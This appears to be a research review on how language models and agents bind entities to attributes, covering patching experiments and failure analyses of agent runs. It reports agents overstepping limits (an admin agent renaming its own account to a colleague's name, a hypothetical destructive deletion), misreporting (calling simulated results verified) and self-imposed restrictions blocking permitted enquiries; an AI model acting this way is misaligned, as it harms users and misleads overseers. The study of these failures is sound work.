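Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, changed the internal states of Llama 2 and OLMo models during inference. One of their premises is that four children are playing in water, and the conclusion is that the children are wet. The researchers moved the model's state at the premise along a direction associated with truth, then measured whether the state at the conclusion moved along the same direction. Their results suggest that this direction helps carry a premise's effect to its conclusion.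 But the direction represents whether a statement is true, not which attribute belongs to which entity, and the test measured the model's internal state rather than its answer.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a third design, in which a model is given several facts about invented names and asked a question that takes more than one step. The study then replaces the model's internal state for one fact with the state from a prompt in which that fact is different, and checks whether the final answer changes to match. As controls, it also patches random positions and inserts names that do not occur in the text. All the facts are stated as true, so the design would need a version with a supposition to test counterfactual reasoning.

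A combined experiment could use this text:

"Pete loves jam. Ann loves pie. Rosa sells jam, Karl sells pie, Mina sells cheese and Omar sells honey."

In one version, the text continues, "Ann's taste has changed, and she now loves cheese." In the other, it continues, "Suppose Ann loved cheese instead." Both end with the question of who sells the food that Ann loves in the situation just described. Both require the same inference, and the correct answer is "Mina" each time. The answer "Karl" would suggest that the model used Ann's original taste, "Rosa" that it used Pete's, and "Omar" that it guessed or looked up the wrong seller. The researcher can assign foods to sellers at random so that the model's stored knowledge doesn't make any of these answers more likely.

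The experiment would have four steps:

1. **Find the pairing.** In a source run, Ann loves honey in the supposed situation, but Rosa sells honey and Omar sells jam. Patch the state that seems to carry Ann's supposed taste into the original text. If the model uses this pairing to reach its answer, it should now say "Omar". Neither run gives that answer without the patch.
2. **Read it when the model fails.** Use a probe on the trials with wrong answers to find out whether that state contains cheese, pie or jam.
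3. **Repair it.** On the same trials, patch in the state from a successful run where Ann's supposed taste is cheese but a different person sells it. If the answer changes to "Mina", the patch has restored the pairing without supplying the seller's name.
4. **Check the real situation.** After the repair, ask what Ann actually loves. The answer should still be pie in the version with a supposition, but cheese in the version where her taste has changed.

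The first step would also have to establish whether the state holds the word "honey" or a pointer to it, since a pointer could lead to a different item in the original text. Step 4 is necessary because a patch might replace every mention of Ann's taste, which would correct the answer about the hypothetical but make the answer about her actual taste wrong.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
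| The state contains the wrong food, and the repair corrects the answer | Binding error |
| The state contains cheese, but the model still names the wrong seller | Faulty inference, or a correct pairing that the model does not use |
| Errors and repairs are equally common in both versions | A general difficulty with changed pairings |
| Errors are more common with the supposition, and the repair removes the difference | A difficulty with binding supposed values |

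A further version using familiar facts, such as those about Paris and the Eiffel Tower, would measure the effect of stored knowledge. If the model handled invented facts well but answered "France" when the premise placed Paris in Italy, and its internal state still linked Paris to Italy, the error would come from competition with stored knowledge rather than a failure of binding.

Researchers would have to run the experiment on an open model that makes enough mistakes to study but succeeds often enough to provide source runs. They should also test it with and without written reasoning. A model that writes "Ann would love cheese, so we need Mina" has restated the supposed pairing in the text, where later steps can read it directly. Patching the original premise after that point might change nothing, even if the model had needed the pairing to write the sentence.

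## What records of failed agent runs show

An agent is a language model that works through a task by running commands, reading the results and choosing the next step. Planning each step involves supposing what state files, accounts or other objects would be in afterwards. The agent's text describes planned, actual and earlier states, and the agent has to keep them apart.

Suppose an agent has to move photos from a laptop to an empty backup drive. It plans to copy the photos and then delete them from the laptop, but first it has to install a copying program.

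| | Now | After copying | After deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | photos | photos | no photos |
| Backup drive | no photos | photos | photos |

If the agent treats the drive's state in the second column as the present one, it will delete the photos right after installing the program and destroy the only copy. This is a binding error, because the agent gives the drive an attribute from a situation it has only planned. The opposite error can follow a successful copy, when an agent that still pairs the drive with "no photos" copies everything again. A model that applies changes at readout would have to apply the steps it has taken but not those it has only planned.

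The same harmful deletion command could also have other causes. The agent may have run the copy command without checking whether it worked, so the drive's actual state never appeared in its text. Or it may have kept the states apart correctly but left the copying out of its plan.

### How three studies chose and labelled failures

Three studies from 2026 classify failures like this one. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs, mostly of agents repairing software or working in a computer terminal. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. For the software and terminal runs, the researchers also checked existing labels for every step. A step counted as a mistake if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had and led away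 from a solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted 6,967 mistakes into 10 families, using 88 categories the researchers had fixed in advance. Mistakes in acting made up 45.1 per cent and mistakes in planning 24.0 per cent.

*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems as personal assistants in eight simulated worlds, each lasting 60 days. The worlds contained 192 matters that the assistant had to discover and resolve, such as an insurer demanding a premium the user had already paid. Over three runs, the systems failed in 2,096 of 3,456 attempts. The researchers set aside 160 failures that involved only normal limits, such as quotas, and assigned one main cause to each of the other 1,936. Language models proposed these causes, and people checked them against the logs.

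Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the point where an error first entered each of 95 failed runs. The runs came from two public collections in which teams of agents answered questions or wrote programs. They were a pilot set and the first batches the researchers had time to annotate, not a random sample. Claude read each run in full and recorded where the fault began, how it spread and what might have stopped it. The researchers had no second set of human annotations to compare with these records. People had already marked a decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 59 per cent of those 88, the starting point Claude recorded was within one step of that mistake.

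### Where a binding error could appear in the labels

In Rahman and colleagues' scheme, the deletion of the photos could fit at least six categories in six different families.

| Family | Share of all mistakes (%) | Category that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | 45.1 | Destructive action |
| Planning | 24.0 | Skipping a necessary step |
| Reasoning | 10.8 | False assumption about the current state |
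| Tools and environment | 6.9 | Assuming a state without checking it |
| Perception | 1.5 | Believing in a result that the output does not support |
| Memory | 1.2 | Remembering an event that never happened |

Some categories sound closer to binding, such as "confused entities" (mixing up files, variables or versions) in the memory family and "wrong target" (the right operation on the wrong file) in the acting family. Counts of these failures would be unreliable, because two language models often disagreed about how to categorize them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.66 for the family but only 0.30 for the exact category. Rahman and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from single categories.

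The shares also depend on whether one counts all mistakes or only first mistakes. Of the acting mistakes, 35 per cent were new faults, and the rest followed from earlier ones. Acting accounted for 24 per cent of first mistakes, and planning and reasoning together for 46 per cent. If an agent paired a file with the wrong version once and then ran ten commands that failed as a result, the 45.1 per cent could include all ten commands, but the binding error would count at most once.

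The labels in *OptionWorld* are broader, and most could include some binding errors.

| Main problem | Share (%) | Could it be a binding error? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unassembled information | 30.2 | Not if the agent never obtained the fact, but possibly if it read the fact and failed to combine or retain it |
| Failure to take or adjust an available action | 21.3 | Possibly, if the agent treated an old obstacle as a current one |
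| A restriction that the task did not impose | 18.9 | Possibly, if the agent attached a real ban to the wrong action |
| State or updating error | 6.4 | Possibly, but the agent may not have looked up the new state |
| Execution error | 2.0 | Possibly, if the agent named the wrong object in a command |
| Not enough evidence to tell | 21.3 | Unknown |

The 6.4 per cent is the most relevant to variable binding, since it covers decisions that used the wrong matter, date, source or status, or that followed a judgement the agent should have dropped. In one run, Gemini completed an operation on day 6 and received confirmation on day 7, but tried to use the same authorisation again on days 7, 9 and 13. It may still have paired the matter with the status "unfinished", or it may have registered the confirmation but wrongly concluded that the matter needed another attempt.

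State errors made up 13.9 per cent of the classified failures of DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.4 per cent of those of GPT-6 Astra. This difference does not show that Astra binds variables better, because the logs held too little evidence to identify a cause for 38.9 per cent of Astra's failures, and Astra ran in different software from the other systems.

### Facts that the agent had and did not use

Failures that occurred when the model's input contained the right information would be stronger evidence of binding errors. *OptionWorld* saved the model's inputs for two of the three runs of five systems. In 460 of these systems' 1,295 failures (35.5 per cent), the last input before the deadline still contained all the main facts. The share was 75 per cent for DeepSeek (158 of 211 failures) and 28 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 (71 of 253).

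If an agent fails to use facts that are already in its input, the reason cannot be that it did not look them up, but several other explanations remain. The model may have paired every fact correctly and decided to wait. DeepSeek did this after noticing two conflicting records about a user's working hours. It saved a note about the conflict and took no effective action.

Wang and colleagues found that 68 of their 95 runs contained evidence against the error before the final failure. Agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. Those 19 are hard to attribute to binding alone, since the agent had noticed the relevant information. One agent, for example, remarked that its distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

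Wang and colleagues use a run from outside their sample as an illustration, and it comes closer to a mix-up of entities. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it changed the name of its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for Alex to reply. The agent may have lost track of which account belonged to Alex, or it may have changed the name as a crude workaround and then assumed, without checking, that its message had reached Alex.

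### What restoring an earlier state would repair

Wang and colleagues also judged that returning the agent's own state to the moment before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. In the remaining 4, the error had already spread to information that several agents shared.

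The 35 runs do not give a count of binding errors, because restoring an earlier state removes everything the agent has added since, which could be an invented fact, a misread page or a wrong pairing. A binding error might also survive the restoration. If two files have similar names and the text describes them confusingly, the same model could easily mix them up again when it rereads the text. The researchers did not restart any of the agents to test this.

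Some of the failures came from software outside the model. In 55 per cent of the sample's runs of Magentic-One, one of the agent systems, the surrounding software supplied a final answer that no agent had produced, usually after the model provider's content filter had stopped the run.

None of these percentages estimates how often agents make binding errors, or sets an upper or lower limit on it. The figure for Rahman and colleagues' memory family could be too high, because the family includes failures involving information that no longer fits in the model's input, or too low, because binding errors can also appear in the other nine families. The studies did not read or change the models' activations, so they could not check which state the model had paired with which object.

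Collections of failed runs also leave out binding errors in runs that succeed. In *OptionWorld*, agents repeated already completed operations in 69 attempts, 40 of which still counted as successes. Calculating an error rate would require counting every time an agent had to use a pairing, including the times it used the right one.

### How long a task agents can complete

Failure records can also make current agents look worse than they are. The software and terminal runs in Rahman and colleagues' study came from models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, both from 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time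 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had earlier found that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every four months, and the update showed some abilities still improving exponentially.

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the calculation fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks that people have also done. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

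P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* · log *t*)))

and the horizon is the value of *t* at which *a* = *b* · log *t*, because the probability is then one half. The estimate is sensitive to errors in the human times. METR (2026) calculated in March, for an earlier version of the test, that correcting for such errors might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 per cent.

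An agent's success rate on long tasks sets an upper limit on how often binding errors ruin its work. Suppose a task takes 500 steps and a single uncorrected binding error ruins it. If the risk is the same at every step, an agent that succeeds half the time makes such errors at no more than about 0.14 per cent of steps.

But this limit applies only to errors that the agent does not correct. An agent might often mix up two files but recover each time because a test fails. The horizon also comes from tasks with checkable answers, where such feedback is common. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff thought that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful.

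### Keeping the current state outside the model

Agents can write pairings down instead of holding them all internally. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that keep drafts, terminal states and other working material outside the prompt, so that the agent can resume without reconstructing them. Some of the agent designs that *Beyond Memory* (2026) reviews also write out the current state as the task proceeds. In the photo example, a line reading "Copied: no. Deleted: no." would let the agent look up the current state instead of working it out from a long history of plans and commands. Like restating a pairing near the question, this puts the right value where the model can easily retrieve it. It also reduces the number of bindings the model must keep available at once.

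Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how much such records help. Their agents managed projects of up to 18 steps, such as choosing a supplier and placing an order, over a conversation of 44 turns. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and sometimes mentioned a finished step again without wanting it repeated. The agent succeeded only if it carried out every step it should have and no others. The researchers compared four arrangements:

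- **Conversation only.** The agent had to work out the state of each step from the text.
- **Checklist.** The agent also saw an accurate list of which steps were done, blocked, cancelled or still to do.
- **Instruction.** A separate program kept track of the steps and told the agent what the current state implied, for example that a step was already done.
- **Gate.** The program also refused any action that conflicted with its record.

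The table shows the percentage of successful projects for Qwen3-235B, with and without written reasoning at each turn. Each figure comes from 128 projects.

| Arrangement | 10 steps, no reasoning | 10 steps, reasoning | 15 steps, no reasoning | 15 steps, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38 | 80 | 50 | 63 |
| Checklist | 55 | 80 | 59 | 88 |
| Instruction | 84 | 88 | 87 | 95 |
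| Gate | 98 | 95 | 98 | 93 |

The checklist supplies the correct pairings of steps and states, so its effect shows roughly how much the agent gains from not having to track them. The gain was 17 points in the first column, zero in the second, 9 in the third and 25 in the last, though the 9-point gain could be due to chance. Without reasoning, the agent still failed in more than 40 per cent of projects even when it was shown the correct state.

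At least some of these remaining failures were not binding errors. In one project, the agent had already completed step 10 when the user mentioned it again under a new order number. The checklist showed the step as done, and the agent acknowledged this in its reply, but then it carried out the step again. It had retrieved the right state for the right step but did not act on it. A log that showed only the repeated action would make this look like a failure to update.

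Agents did better with a list they wrote themselves than with the accurate checklist. With their own lists and no reasoning, they succeeded in 70 per cent of the 10-step projects and 79 per cent of the 15-step ones, even though nobody checked the lists for errors. Zhang, Kweon and Han suggest that writing down a state influences an agent's later behaviour more strongly than reading it does.

An outside record can move a binding problem without removing it. The separate program has to match each request to the right step. When another model reworded the requests, matching accuracy fell from 100 to about 98 per cent, and the success rate fell from 92 to 58 per cent with instructions and from 100 to 78 per cent with the gate. One wrong match can spoil a project, because an agent that follows the program's reports will skip a step if it is wrongly reported as done.

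The kind of record an agent keeps also matters. In *Push Your Agent* (2026), agents based on GPT-4.1 searched for documents and submitted them for checking. They succeeded on 44.4 per cent of 36 tasks with a record of the pages they had already searched, and on 72.2 per cent with a fuller system that also tracked documents they had seen and could still submit. *InfiAgent* (2026) reports that keeping the state of a task in files made long runs more stable but did not improve the model's reasoning. It also reports that a longer input was no substitute for the files.

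Notes can also preserve mistakes. *OptionWorld* gave Qwen3-Max a false note that it must not contact anyone about a matter. With this note, the model made a permitted enquiry in 5 of 60 trials. With a corrected note that distinguished asking a question from making a commitment, it made the enquiry in all 60. An agent that only rereads a false note will repeat the error, so it also needs to check the environment.

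Wang and colleagues judged that checking beliefs against the environment could have caught the error in 41 of their 95 runs, though they did not test this. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents repairing software still solved the task 72 per cent of the time, although their reasoning missed the mistake in 76 per cent of cases. Agents working in a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19 per cent of the tasks. The researchers attribute the gap to failing tests and error messages, which software work provides more often. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback.

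Checks are most valuable just before an action that changes something. The *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) cites an earlier study, SABER, in which such actions made up about 14 to 18 per cent of an agent's steps. One wrong action that changed something lowered the odds of success by 57 to 82 per cent, compared with 7 to 15 per cent for a similar error that changed nothing. In the photo example, the agent should list the contents of the backup drive immediately before deleting anything from the laptop. If the drive is empty, the listing will show that at the end of the text, whether the agent had confused the plan with reality or had never looked.
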